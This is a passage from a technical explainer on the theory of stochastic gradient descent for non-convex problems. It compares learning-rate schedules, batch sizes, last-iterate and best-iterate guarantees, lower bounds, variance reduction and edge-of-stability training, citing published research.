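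Ghadimi and Lan give two alternatives to the constant rate, both capped at 1/L. The increasing schedule is η_t = D√t/(σT), which equals D/(σ√T) times √(t/T). The decreasing schedule is η_t = D/(σ(tT)^(1/4)), which equals D/(σ√T) times (t/T)^(−1/4). Ghadimi and Lan give an intuitive reason for each. The algorithm picks its output at random, favouring steps where the rate is high, so a decreasing schedule lets it stop sooner, on average 43 per cent of the way through the run, compared with 60 per cent for the increasing schedule. An increasing schedule might suit the later steps, when local information about the gradient has improved. They expected the better choice to vary from problem to problem.

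### How much the shape matters

To compare shapes fairly, each one should have its best scale. Minimising (D² + σ²Q)/(2S) over the scale gives σ²Q = D² for every shape. All tuned schedules therefore have the same Q and differ only in how much S they get for it. The bound becomes κDσ/√T, where

κ = √(mean of η_t²) / (mean of η_t)

A constant rate has κ = 1. For cosine decay, which follows half a cosine wave from the peak down to zero, the mean is 1/2 of the peak and the mean square is 3/8 of the peak squared, so κ = √(3/8)/(1/2) ≈ 1.22. The table gives κ for several shapes and the corresponding peak rate in units of D/(σ√T). Values that depend on T are for a million steps.

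| Shape | Best peak rate | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 1 |
| Constant, then linear decay to zero over the last tenth | 1.04 | 1.02 |
| Increasing as √t | 1.41 | 1.06 |
| Decreasing as t^(−1/4) | 22.4 | 1.06 |
| Linear decay to zero | 1.73 | 1.15 |
| Cosine decay to zero | 1.63 | 1.22 |
| Three equal stages, each with a tenth of the previous rate | 1.72 | 1.57 |
| Exponential decay to a thousandth of the initial rate | 3.72 | 1.86 |
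| Decreasing as 1/√t | 264 | 1.90 |

The second row is a schedule for language models that Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime Pretraining*, call warmup-stable-decay, without its short warm-up.

A constant rate minimizes this bound, with or without the LQ term. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, S is at most √(TQ), with equality only when all the rates are equal. Replacing any non-constant schedule with the constant one that has the same Q therefore raises S and lowers the full bound of Theorem 2.1.

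The penalties for other shapes are small, though. Since the bound falls as 1/√T, a cosine schedule needs κ² = 1.5 times as many steps as a constant one for the same guarantee. If the largest rate in a schedule is at most ten times the smallest, κ is at most 1.74, however the rate varies in between. Even a schedule that is constant for the first tenth of the run and zero afterwards only has κ = √10 ≈ 3.2. *Bandwidth-based Step-Sizes for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Wang and Johansson, 2021) proved guarantees of this kind for rates that may vary freely inside a band, including cyclic ones.

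S and Q don't depend on the order of the rates. A cosine schedule run backwards, starting near zero and ending at its peak, has the same κ as the usual one. So the bound cannot explain why people decay the learning rate instead of raising it.

The schedules seem to rank very differently in experiments. In *A Second look at Exponential and Cosine Step Sizes*, Li, Zhuang and Orabona (2020) tuned several schedules for a 100-layer network that classifies images from the CIFAR-100 dataset. The average test accuracy was 59.0 per cent with a constant rate, 63.4 per cent with a 1/√t schedule, 74.0 per cent with exponential decay and 75.0 per cent with cosine decay. The constant rate also had by far the highest training loss, 1.15 against 0.09 for cosine, so differences in generalisation don't fully explain the gap in accuracy.

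Part of the explanation is that Theorem 2.1 applies to a randomly chosen iterate, while the experiment evaluated the last one. Under a cosine schedule, the random iterate has only about a 0.16 per cent chance of coming from the last tenth of training. If the low rates at the end of a run improve the final model, the bound will barely reflect that improvement.

The theorem bounds the size of the gradient but doesn't address which minimum SGD ends up near, which people also care about when they choose a schedule. Wang and Johansson ran SGD 10,000 times on a function with four local minima, one of them global. It finished nearest the global minimum in 21 per cent of runs with a small constant rate, 93 per cent with a large constant rate and 85 per cent with a rate that started large and dropped in stages. The large constant rate left the final points widely scattered, while the staged schedule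 brought them close to the minimum.

### When the horizon is unknown

All of this assumes that the user knows T before training starts. Often they don't, for example because more data may arrive later. An any-time schedule uses rates that do not depend on T, so that a guarantee holds wherever the run stops.

The usual example is η_t = c/√t. Its S of about 2c√T is fine, but its Q is about c²(ln T + 0.58), which keeps growing with T. This makes κ larger for this shape than for the others in the table, and makes it grow like √(log T). The table's value of 1.90 is also slightly too favorable, because it uses the best c, which depends on T. With c = D/σ, which can be set without knowing T, the factor multiplying Dσ/√T is 3.9 at a million steps and grows in proportion to log T.

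A rough guess at T removes most of that increase. If c is the best value for a million steps and the run stops at ten thousand, the factor is 1.61, compared with 1.58 for the best c at that length. With a constant rate, a wrong guess at T matters much more. A rate that is too large or too small by a factor of ρ multiplies the best bound by (ρ + 1/ρ)/2, as with a wrong guess for D. Stopping at a quarter of the planned length corresponds to ρ = 2 and makes the bound 25 per cent larger. Stopping at a hundredth of the planned length, or running for a hundred times as long, corresponds to ρ = 10 and makes the bound about five times the best one.

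Another approach is to plan for a short run and double the planned number of steps each time it is reached. Attia and Koren (2024), in *How Free is Parameter-Free Stochastic Optimization?*, mention this as a standard trick that preserves the rate up to logarithmic factors. If SGD continues from where the previous stage ended, the logarithm appears because each stage uses the constant rate suited to its own length and adds the same amount to Q, while the number of stages grows like log T. The learning rate then decreases in steps that approximate the 1/√t schedule.

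If each stage instead starts again from θ_1, the logarithm disappears. The last completed stage always contains at least about a quarter of all the steps so far, so its bound is at most about twice the bound when T is known in advance. In principle, not knowing T worsens the bound by at most a constant factor, but few people would want to discard a trained model every time the planned number of steps doubles.

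Wang, Magnússon and Johansson (2021), in *On the Convergence of Step Decay Step-Size for Stochastic Optimization*, remove the logarithm without restarting. They keep the 1/√t schedule but choose the output with probability proportional to 1/η_t, so that later points are more likely. The proof divides the inequality for each step by η_t² before summing, so every step contributes noise of Lσ²/2 instead of an amount proportional to 1/t. The function values no longer cancel in the sum, because each now has a different weight. To bound the remaining terms, they assume that f has an upper bound as well as a lower one.

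This assumption fails even for the toy quadratic. It also fails for the usual classification loss, which grows without limit as the probability given to the correct class approaches zero. When the assumption holds, let M be the largest value of f − f*, which is at least Δ. With the approximations behind the table, the new weighting gives a factor of about 1.5√(M/Δ). At a million steps, this improves on 1.90 only if f − f* never exceeds about 1.6 times its starting value.

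Any-time schedules can do well in practice. Meterez and colleagues found that constant and 1/√t learning rates, with weight averaging, came close to separately tuned cosine runs on small language models.

### Learning rates that are too high or too low

The formula (ρ + 1/ρ)/2 holds for every schedule shape, provided that the rates stay well below 1/L. That the shape makes no difference is partly a limitation of the bound. *Learning Rate Annealing Improves Tuning Robustness in Stochastic Optimization* (Attia and Koren, 2025) shows that for the last iterate on convex problems, a peak rate ten times too high can worsen the result by a factor of 10 with a constant rate but, up to constants, by only about 2.2 with linear decay and 1.6 with cosine decay.

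Underestimating L can do more harm than overestimating it. Overestimating L by up to a factor of √T preserves the 1/√T rate, as explained in the previous section. Underestimating it can push the learning rate η above 2/L, where Theorem 2.1 no longer applies. On a quadratic with curvature L, an exact gradient step multiplies the distance to the minimum by |1 − ηL|. This factor exceeds 1 when η is above 2/L, so a constant rate that high makes SGD diverge even without noise.

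A 1/√t schedule eventually falls below 2/L, but before then θ can move far from the minimum. For example, suppose f(θ) = 5θ², so that L = 10, and we run noiseless gradient descent from θ = 1 with η_t = 1/√t. The first step multiplies θ by −9 and the second by about −6. After 24 steps, θ is about 50 million away from the minimum. The learning rate then becomes small enough to bring θ back, and at step 100, where the rate is exactly 1/L, θ reaches the minimum.

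On other functions SGD may not recover so neatly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Two Sides of One Coin*, study the schedule η/√t when η is chosen without knowing L. They prove that the average squared gradient norm still falls like log T/√T, but if η is above 1/L, their bound contains the factor

(4e)^τ, where τ is η²L² − 1, rounded up

This factor is about 1,300 when η = 2/L, about 10²⁵ when η = 5/L, and above 10¹⁰² when η = 10/L. A guarantee with such a constant is useless for any run that could take place.

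The exponential reflects how gradient descent can behave in the worst case, even without noise. Yang and colleagues construct a one-dimensional function on which gradient descent starts in a steep valley, bounces outwards while the learning rates are too high, and lands at the top of a very wide, flat valley. The gradient shrinks slowly from there, and the number of steps needed to reach a given tolerance grows exponentially with η²L². They also saw SGD run into very large gradients when they trained a three-layer network on handwritten digits with a poorly chosen learning rate.

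Adaptive methods can avoid the exponential dependence by taking smaller steps when gradients are large. In AdaGrad-norm, the step size is η divided by the square root of a constant plus the sum of all squared gradient norms so far. Yang and colleagues show that its bound depends only polynomially on η and L. However, they also show that a method that divides each stochastic gradient by its norm, without momentum, can fail to converge when there is noise.

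A simpler remedy is to try several learning rates. Attia and Koren's 2024 method runs SGD with constant rates that double from one run to the next, takes a few random points from each run, and chooses among them by estimated gradient norm, as in Ghadimi and Lan's two-phase method. If the user knows the right rate only to within a factor of a million, 20 rates cover the range. Each run gets about a twentieth of the computation, which raises the noise part of the bound by a factor of about √20 ≈ 4.5. Choosing reliably adds further logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes that the error of a stochastic gradient never exceeds σ, although assuming light-tailed noise would also suffice.

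In theory, then, not knowing L, D and σ need not weaken the guarantee much. According to *Tuning-Free Stochastic Optimization* (2024), an algorithm that has only loose ranges for these quantities can match one standard guarantee for tuned SGD up to logarithmic factors, but no such algorithm can match a stronger guarantee with high probability.

### Batch size

With minibatches of b independent examples, σ²/b replaces σ², and the best constant rate becomes

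η = D√b/(σ√T), with a bound of Dσ/√(bT)

The total number of examples processed is N = bT. As long as noise dominates, the guarantee depends on N and not on the batch size b. For a fixed number of steps, the best learning rate is proportional to √b. For a fixed number of examples, T = N/b, so the best learning rate is Db/(σ√N), which is proportional to b.

The second rule stops working when the rate reaches 1/L. The table below uses the earlier example (L = 10 and D = σ = 1) with a budget of a million examples. The bound is L(D²/(Tη) + σ²η/b), the simplified form from the previous section.

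| Batch size b | Steps T | Learning rate η | Bound on E‖∇f(θ_R)‖² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 0.01 | 0.020 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.020 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 0.101 |

Up to a batch size of 100, larger batches reduce the number of steps with no downside. Above that size, the learning rate cannot increase further, and the run has too few steps to make enough progress.

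*Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Umeda and Iiduka, 2024) lets the batch size b_t change during training, and the sum of η_t²/b_t replaces Q in its bound. If the batch size and the peak rate η stay fixed as T grows, the noise part of the bound levels off at a value proportional to Q/S, which is η for a constant rate, 3η/4 for cosine decay and 2η/3 for linear decay to zero.

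Umeda and Iiduka conclude that cosine and polynomial decay are better than a constant rate in this respect. They compare schedules with the same peak, so the advantage they find comes from the decaying schedules' lower average rate and does not contradict the table of shapes. A constant rate of 3η/4 would level off at least as low as a cosine schedule with peak η, and it would get there sooner because the cosine schedule's average rate is only η/2.

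If the batch size grows geometrically, the sum of η_t²/b_t stays finite even at a constant learning rate. Umeda and Iiduka show that the expected squared gradient norm then falls as 1/T, the rate of gradient descent without noise. But T counts steps, and later steps process many more examples. If the batch doubles every thousand steps, the first 20,000 steps process about a million times as many examples as the first thousand. Slower growth uses fewer examples. With b_t = t and a constant learning rate, T steps use about N = T²/2 examples, and the expected squared gradient norm falls as (log T)/T. Up to the logarithm, that is about 1/√N, which is no better than the ordinary rate.

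Increasing the learning rate along with the batch size provably speeds up convergence further, if the batch size grows faster than the square of the learning rate. The learning rate must still stay below 2/L, so it can only keep increasing for a limited part of a run.

### Theorems for particular schedules

Li and colleagues gave what they believed were the first convergence guarantees for exponential and cosine schedules. They assume that f is L-smooth and bounded below, and that the noise variance is at most a‖∇f‖² + b, which allows more noise where the gradient is larger. Setting a = 0 gives Ghadimi and Lan's assumption. The initial learning rate is 1/(cL(1 + a)) for some c > 1, and the output is an iterate chosen at random, with iterate t having probability proportional to η_t.

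For the cosine schedule, the part of the bound due to the starting gap is 4cL(1 + a)Δ/(T − 1), and the noise part is proportional to 1/c. Li and colleagues set c in proportion to √T so that both parts fall as 1/√T. This makes the initial learning rate proportional to 1/√T, as in Corollary 2.2. When a = 0, the same rate follows from S and Q in Theorem 2.1. The exponential schedule gets the same rate with an extra logarithm, because its final learning rate is on the order of 1/T of its initial one and so falls by a larger factor as T grows.

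Wang and Johansson call this restriction on the initial rate impractical for long runs. People usually decay the rate so that they can start with a large one, but here the starting rate has to shrink as the total number of steps grows.

Li and colleagues can drop the restriction if f satisfies the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition:

½‖∇f(θ)‖² ≥ μ(f(θ) − f*) for every θ and some μ > 0

A function of this kind can be non-convex, but all its stationary points are global minima. The initial rate can then be 1/(L(1 + a)) regardless of the number of steps T or the noise level, and the guarantee covers the function value at the last iterate. If b = 0, the error falls exponentially with T, though the exponential schedule has a logarithmic factor in the exponent. Otherwise the error falls roughly as 1/T for the exponential schedule and as 1/T^(2/3) for the cosine. Decay helps here because the same schedule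 makes fast progress early on and suppresses noise at the end. But the condition excludes bad stationary points, which are the main difficulty of non-convex optimisation.

Wang and colleagues analyze step decay, in which the rate stays constant for a stage and then drops by a factor of α. They use (log_α T)/2 stages of equal length and an initial rate of at most 1/L. With α = 10 and a million steps, there are three stages, with rates η_1, η_1/10 and η_1/100. In general the last rate is αη_1/√T, so the last rate, rather than the first, depends on the total number of steps T. The expected squared gradient norm falls as log T/√T.

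This result depends on how the output is chosen. If the probability of returning the point from step t were proportional to η_t, the three-stage example would return a point from the last stage less than 1 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues make it proportional to 1/η_t, which raises the figure to 90 per cent and brings the theorem much closer to the practice of keeping the final model. Like their result for 1/√t, this one requires f to have an upper bound. They prove the same log T/√T rate for exponential decay from an initial rate of up to 1/L.

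Again assuming that f is bounded above, Wang and Johansson remove the remaining logarithm by making each stage α times longer than the one before, starting with √T steps. For a million steps and α = 10, the first three stages last 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 steps, and the remaining 889,000 steps have a learning rate of η_1/1000. So the step-decay schedule with the best guarantee keeps the rate constant for 89 per cent of the run, at a value proportional to 1/√T, much like the schedule Ghadimi and Lan proposed.

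## What the guarantee says about the final model, and whether it can be improved

Theorem 2.1 bounds the expected squared gradient norm at a random point on the training path. The bound also covers the best point on the path, but that point is hard to find. The theorem does not cover the last point, which is the model people keep, or show that the parameters converge, although people often use it as if it did.

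### The best iterate

A minimum cannot exceed an average, so at least one of the T steps has an expected squared gradient norm within the theorem's bound. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) uses this argument to derive a best-iterate guarantee. *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods* (2026) proves a version for single runs. If the learning rate is proportional to 1/t^(1/2+a), with a between 0 and 1/2, and never exceeds 1/L, then with probability one the smallest squared gradient norm in the first t steps falls faster than 1/t^(1/2−a).

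These results show that a good point exists but don't identify it. In the earlier example with σ = 1 and a million steps, the bound was about 0.02. Averaging 500 stochastic gradients at one point estimates the gradient there with an expected squared error of at most 0.002, which is accurate enough to be useful. Doing this at all million points would take 500 million gradient computations, 500 times as many as the training run.

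Even then, the point with the lowest estimate might rank first only because of an error in that estimate. If the noise is known only to have bounded variance, the number of samples that Ghadimi and Lan's two-phase analysis requires per candidate grows in proportion to the number of candidates. That is practical for eight candidates but not for a million. As Mertikopoulos, Hallak and colleagues (2020) point out in *On the Almost Sure Convergence of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Problems*, anyone who could compute exact gradients throughout the run could use ordinary gradient descent instead.

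### The last iterate

The average gradient can be small while the last one is large. Drori and Shamir (2019) show this in *The Complexity of Finding Stationary Points with Stochastic Gradient Descent* with a step-shaped function of one variable. The function equals −1/2 for x below −1 and 1/2 for x above 1. In between, its slope is 1 − 2x² when |x| is at most 1/2 and 2(1 − |x|)² when |x| is between 1/2 and 1. It is smooth with L = 2, and Δ is at most 1.

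In one example, noiseless gradient descent on this function starts from x = 0.9989933, where the slope is about 0.000002, and uses learning rate 1/L = 0.5. After 890 steps x is still above 0.99. The descent then speeds up, and the thousandth point lands almost exactly on x = 0. The squared gradient is 1 at that point, but its average over the thousand points is about 0.0018.

A starting point like this exists for every T. If x starts far enough to the right, the whole path stays on the upper plateau, and if it starts far enough to the left, the path stays on the lower one. The last point depends continuously on the first, so some starting point in between puts the last point at zero. The same argument works for the average of the iterates, or any other output that depends continuously on the iterates and gradients.

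To handle noise, Drori and Shamir place the step along one of many coordinates. The total variance is at most σ², so with enough coordinates at least one has very little noise, and the path along it is almost the same as without noise. For any T and any δ > 0, they show that there is a problem with L = 2 and Δ at most 1 on which the output has a gradient norm of at least 1/2 with probability at least 1 − δ. Therefore no bound on the last iterate of SGD can hold for all smooth functions unless it depends on the number of parameters.

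So Ghadimi and Lan's random choice of output avoids the problem as well as simplifying the proof. Other ways to avoid it are to select the output by a discontinuous rule, such as taking the candidate with the smallest estimated gradient, or to judge the run by several points instead of one.

However, the counterexample depends on an unlucky stopping time. The squared gradient exceeds 0.1 at only four steps of the run, and ten steps after the bad stopping time the gradient is down to 0.011. If the average is small on a given function, few stopping times can be bad, but the theorem does not rule out that the planned one is among them.

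With a constant learning rate, the average squared gradient norm over the last tenth of the steps is at most ten times the average over all steps, because squared norms cannot be negative. So for large T, the last tenth must include points with small gradients. *Demystifying the Myths and Legends of Non-Convex Convergence of SGD* (Dutta, Bergou and Boucherouite, 2023) proves results of this kind and estimates how dense such points are among the final iterates. In the example above, the average over the last hundred points is 0.018, but the last point is still bad.

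Even on convex functions, the last iterate can be worse than an average of the iterates. Ou, Paudice and Wang (2026) show in *Nearly Tight Almost Sure Convergence Rates for the Last iterate of SGD* that, along a single endless run, the error in f at the last iterate cannot in general fall faster than about 1/t^(1/3), while the error at a suitable average falls at nearly 1/√t.

### Convergence of the parameters

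With a constant learning rate and noise that does not shrink to zero, the parameters do not converge. In the toy problem with learning rate 0.1, θ eventually fluctuates around the minimum at 3 indefinitely, typically about 0.5 away from it.

Shrinking learning rates can give convergence under stronger assumptions. Mertikopoulos and colleagues assume that f is smooth and its gradient is bounded. They also assume that the region where f is below any given level less than its supremum is bounded, and that the region where the gradient norm is below some positive threshold is bounded. If the noise has a finite q-th moment, the learning rate can be proportional to 1/t^p for any p with 2/(q + 2) < p ≤ 1. Finite variance alone (q = 2) allows any p above 1/2 and up to 1, and noise with lighter tails allows slower decay.

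Under these conditions, SGD converges with probability one to a connected set of stationary points on which f is constant. The set could be a single point or the floor of a long valley, along which the parameters might keep drifting. The theorem gives no convergence rate. Its assumptions also exclude several of the simple functions discussed so far, because log(1 + x²) and Drori and Shamir's step have small gradients arbitrarily far from the origin, and the toy quadratic has an unbounded gradient.

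Mertikopoulos and colleagues do give a convergence rate near a minimum where f curves upwards in every direction. If SGD starts close enough, with a suitable learning rate proportional to 1/(t + m)^p, it stays nearby with high probability. Among runs that stay nearby, the expected squared distance from the minimum falls as 1/t^p. This guarantee applies to the last iterate, but it doesn't cover how SGD gets near such a minimum. The result led them to suggest a final phase of training with a falling learning rate. When they trained an 18-layer image classifier at a constant learning rate and then added such a phase, the training loss improved from every checkpoint where they tried it.

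### Avoiding saddles

None of this rules out saddle points, where the gradient is also zero. Mertikopoulos and colleagues prove that SGD avoids strict saddles, which are stationary points where f curves downwards in at least one direction. If the learning rate is proportional to 1/t^p with 0 < p ≤ 1, SGD has zero probability of converging to a smooth connected set of such saddles from any starting point. This result requires the nonzero curvatures to stay bounded away from zero along the set.

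This requires two more assumptions about the noise. Its size must have a fixed limit, and it must push in every direction by at least some fixed amount on average. The earlier saddle x² − y² shows why direction matters. If the noise affects only x, a run that starts at (1, 0) stays on the line y = 0 and heads for the saddle. Any noise in y pushes the run off this line, and its distance from the line then grows.

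According to Mertikopoulos and colleagues, the condition on direction holds when the objective averages at least as many generic examples as there are parameters. With fewer examples than parameters, minibatch noise cannot satisfy it, because the errors are combinations of the examples' deviations from the mean gradient, and the deviations of n examples span at most n − 1 dimensions. SGD may still escape saddles in that case, but this theorem doesn't prove it.

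The theorem also leaves out plateaus and stationary points without downward curvature, such as x = 0 for the function x³. It describes an endless run, so SGD could spend a very long time near a saddle before leaving. Ge and colleagues had earlier proved a finite-time result for functions on which every point has a large gradient, clear downward curvature or a nearby local minimum. On these functions, SGD with noise added in all directions gets close to a local minimum with high probability.

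### The best possible rate for SGD

Drori and Shamir show that a better proof could not improve the 1/√T rate for SGD without further assumptions. They apply the tolerance ε to the gradient norm, as do most of the papers below. The rates here are for the squared norm, so their 1/ε⁴ becomes 1/ε².

The objective f has a constant slope G along the first coordinate. At each step, the noise moves the parameters by η_tσ, in one direction or the other, along a coordinate that no earlier step has used. Along this coordinate, f rises to a flat shelf of height Lη_t²σ²/16, where the step lands. The slope along the coordinate is zero at both the start and the end of the step, so SGD never evaluates the gradient on the rise, and the gradient norm is G at every iterate.

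Each step lowers f by η_tG² along the first coordinate and raises it by Lη_t²σ²/16 along the new one. The net decrease is largest at η_t = 8G²/(Lσ²), where it equals 4G⁴/(Lσ²). To keep the starting gap within Δ, T such steps can lower f by only about Δ in total, so on long runs G can be as large as

G² ≈ (σ/2)√(LΔ/T)

Drori and Shamir then change f only away from the points that SGD visits, so that f has a lower bound but the run stays the same.

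With the best constant learning rate, Theorem 2.1 gives an upper bound of about σ√(2LΔ/T), which is only 2√2 ≈ 2.8 times the lower bound. With L = 10, Δ = 5 and σ = 1, reaching a squared gradient norm of 0.01 takes at least about 125,000 steps on the worst function, and about a million steps are always enough. The gradient on the worst function is the same at every iterate, so it doesn't matter whether one picks a random iterate, the best or the last. The lower bound also covers weighted sums of the iterates and the usual adaptive step sizes.

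The function in this proof is artificial. It has as many parameters as there are steps, and its shape is tailored to the schedule. But Drori and Shamir get the same rate for convex quadratics with Gaussian noise, if the output is one of the iterates and the schedule is a standard one. If S is small, SGD makes little progress along directions of low curvature, and for any S of at least 1/L there is a quadratic on which the squared gradient norm stays above Δ/(25S). If the learning rate is a large constant η, noise keeps the squared norm above roughly Lησ²/4, unless Δ is smaller still. No constant learning rate makes both bounds fall faster than 1/√T. So the noise in individual iterates is enough to produce this rate, even when the function is convex.

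Heavy-tailed noise causes a different problem in single runs. *Can SGD Handle Heavy-Tailed Noise?* (2025) constructs a one-dimensional function on which a rare large error pushes SGD over a barrier and onto a long slope with a constant gradient. SGD then spends the rest of the run descending that slope.

### The best possible rate for any method

*Lower Bounds for Non-Convex Stochastic Optimization* (Arjevani, Foster and colleagues, 2019) extends the 1/ε² lower bound to every method that accesses f through noisy gradients with bounded variance. The bound holds even if the method uses randomness, queries several points with the same random sample, and uses exact values of f.

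Their function has a long chain of coordinates that a method must find in order. The gradient shows the next coordinate only after the method has moved along the previous one, and the gradient stays large until the method has found them all. Without noise, each gradient reveals one more coordinate, and the chain can have on the order of LΔ/ε coordinates.

The noise hides the next coordinate most of the time. With probability p, the stochastic gradient includes that component, multiplied by 1/p, and otherwise it shows zero. This is right on average, and the variance stays within σ² if p is on the order of ε/σ². Finding each coordinate then takes about σ²/ε attempts, so the whole chain takes on the order of

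(LΔ/ε) × (σ²/ε) = LΔσ²/ε²

The first factor is the number of steps needed to optimise without noise, and the second is the number of samples needed to estimate one gradient accurately. In the running example with ε = 0.01, noiseless gradient descent needs 2LΔ/ε = 10,000 steps and estimating a gradient takes σ²/ε = 100 samples. Their product is a million, the number of steps that Theorem 2.1 gives for SGD.

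For convex functions, the two costs add instead. *The Complexity of Making the Gradient Small in Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2019) gives the cost of Allen-Zhu's multi-round method as an optimisation term of order LR/√ε plus a noise term of order σ²/ε, up to logarithms, where R bounds the distance to a minimum. In the running example with R = 1, each term is 100 before constants and logarithms.

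The general lower bound settles the exponent but is a poor guide to the actual number of steps. For methods like SGD that move only along coordinates revealed by earlier gradients, the constants in the proof of Arjevani and colleagues make the lower bound about a hundred million times smaller than the upper bound for SGD. The lower bound also requires more parameters as ε shrinks. For this class of methods, it holds even if f is a mean over a finite dataset and the method picks which example to use, but the dataset in the construction is extremely large. On a dataset of ordinary size, a method can always compute the exact gradient.

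### Faster rates

Acceleration does not get around the bound. Nesterov's accelerated method uses information from earlier steps to make faster progress on convex functions. Ghadimi and Lan (2013) adapted it to noisy non-convex problems in *Accelerated Gradient Methods for Nonconvex Nonlinear and Stochastic Programming*. With the best choice of step size, their bound on the expected squared gradient norm at a random point is

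21LΔ/(4T) + 4σ√(LΔ/T)

The second term has the same form as in Corollary 2.2, but its constant is 4 instead of 2√2. At a million steps in the running example, the accelerated bound is 0.0285, compared with 0.0201 for SGD. The accelerated method has an advantage when f is convex, where it needs on the order of 1/ε^(4/3) stochastic gradients to make the squared gradient norm small. On non-convex functions, acceleration does not reduce the number of gradients needed to average out the noise, and the lower bound of Arjevani and colleagues implies that no other way of combining the same noisy gradients can improve the exponent.

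Variance reduction does improve it, by using more information about the noise. It requires the stochastic gradient for a given sample z to change smoothly with the parameters:

E‖g(θ, z) − g(θ′, z)‖² ≤ L̄²‖θ − θ′‖²

This condition is stronger than smoothness of f, which limits only how fast the average of g(θ, z) over z can change with θ. The method must also compute gradients at two points with the same sample. It can then keep a running estimate of the gradient and add g(θ_t, z) − g(θ_{t−1}, z) after each step. When the step is short, this difference has little noise, and an occasional large batch stops errors from building up. In the toy problem, the difference is θ_t − θ_{t−1} for every example, so one exact gradient at the start would make all later estimates exact.

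Two algorithms of this type, SPIDER and SNVRG, need on the order of L̄Δσ/ε^1.5 + σ²/ε stochastic gradients. Arjevani and colleagues prove that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor under these assumptions. Ignoring constants and taking L̄ = L, SGD needs about σ/√ε times as many gradients, which is 10 times as many in the running example.

Another way to improve the guarantee is to assume that the curvature of f also changes at a limited rate, meaning that the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is Lipschitz. Fang and colleagues used this assumption to reduce the exponent of 1/ε from 2 to 1.75 for a version of SGD with restarts, and to guarantee that the output is not near a strict saddle. As Drori and Shamir explain, the result also required the noise to be well spread out and the output to be an average over an adaptively chosen final stretch of the run, and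 the bound depends logarithmically on the number of parameters. The averaging is essential with standard schedules, because individual SGD iterates still need on the order of 1/ε² steps on Drori and Shamir's quadratics, which have constant curvature.

The table compares these rates for ε = 0.0001, with every constant and logarithm left out.

| Assumptions beyond smooth f and bounded variance | Method | Order | At ε = 0.0001 |
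|---|---|---|---|
| None | SGD | 1/ε² | 100,000,000 |
| Smoothly changing curvature, well-spread noise | SGD with restarts and averaging | 1/ε^1.75 | 10,000,000 |
| Smooth gradient for each sample, two gradients per sample | SPIDER, SNVRG | 1/ε^1.5 | 1,000,000 |
| Convex f | Allen-Zhu's multi-round SGD | 1/ε | 10,000 |

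## Whether neural-network training meets the theorem's assumptions

Theorem 2.1 assumes a smooth objective, gradient noise with bounded variance, and SGD steps that use unbiased gradient estimates. Neural-network training violates all three assumptions to some degree. The theorem's conclusion could still hold, so researchers have also measured the gradients directly.

### Smoothness

Few neural-network objectives are smooth over the whole parameter space. Rectified linear units introduce kinks, and even in networks without these units, curvature grows without limit because layers multiply one another. For example, a model with parameters u and v, output uv and target 1 has loss (1 − uv)². Along the line u = v, the largest curvature is 2 at the origin, 4 at the minimum and about 600 at u = v = 10.

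The proof uses the smoothness inequality only between consecutive points of the run, so it is enough to bound the curvature along the steps that SGD takes. However, this curvature depends on the learning rate, which is a harder problem than the lack of a global bound.

Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, trained many networks with exact gradients and tracked the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. With a learning rate of η, the sharpness tended to rise during training until it reached about 2/η and then stayed at or just above that value, in a regime they call the edge of stability. On a quadratic, a sharpness above 2/η makes gradient descent diverge. In one small image classifier trained with η = 0.01, the parameters began to oscillate more and more widely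 once the sharpness passed 200, and the loss spiked about 215 steps later. But the loss then went on falling, with many short-term increases.

The theorem gives no guarantee at the edge of stability, because with a constant rate η the denominator of its bound is Tη(2 − Lη), which is zero when L = 2/η. Lowering the rate doesn't necessarily help. When Cohen and colleagues cut it from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness rose again until it reached the new threshold of 300.

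A low enough learning rate avoids the problem but makes training much slower. When Cohen and colleagues approximated training with infinitesimal steps on a standard image network, a VGG with batch normalisation, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to 2,227.6. A stable rate would have to be below 2/2,227.6, or about 0.0009, and training would take at least 16,622 steps, about 50 times the 329 it took at a rate of 0.16. The theorem could cover the slower run, but people would choose the faster one.

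It is hard to set the learning rate from a measured L, because L can itself change with the learning rate. At η = 0.16 the threshold is 12.5, so someone who measured the sharpness late in that run would find roughly that value. If they then halved the rate to be safe, the sharpness could rise to 25.

### Why training does not diverge

Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, explain how gradient descent survives at the edge. Suppose the parameters oscillate around a point w with displacement x along u, the direction of greatest curvature. If S is the sharpness, the gradient is approximately

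∇f(w + xu) ≈ ∇f(w) + xS(w)u + ½x²∇S(w)

The second term causes the oscillation. The third is the gradient of the sharpness, so each step also moves the parameters towards lower sharpness, by an amount that grows with the square of the oscillation's size.

The function ½yx² shows this in two dimensions. Its curvature in the x direction is y, and its slope in the y direction is ½x². With η = 1, the threshold is 2. If gradient descent starts at x = 0.01 and y = 2.1, x changes sign at every step and initially grows by about 10 per cent a step. After 35 steps, x has reached about 0.15 in size and pushed y just below 2. The oscillation then dies out, and y settles at about 1.89.

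In a neural network, sharpness then tends to rise again and the cycle repeats. Cohen, Damian and colleagues average over the oscillations to get a differential equation, the central flow, which follows the smoothed path of gradient descent. Their derivation is informal, but the equation accurately predicts long training runs on several architectures. It does not explain why sharpness tends to rise.

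In Theorem 2.1, L is a fixed property of f that limits the learning rate. At the edge of stability, the learning rate limits the curvature instead, so low curvature is a result of training rather than a precondition for it.

### Curvature with minibatches

The experiments with exact gradients may exaggerate the problem for SGD. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained small networks with minibatches on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and SVHN. What settled at 2/η was "batch sharpness", the average curvature of each minibatch's own loss along that minibatch's gradient:

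E[g_B · H_B g_B] / E‖g_B‖²

where g_B and H_B are the gradient and second-derivative matrix of the loss on minibatch B. The sharpness of the full objective settled lower, and smaller batches made it lower still. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) offers an explanation for this gap.

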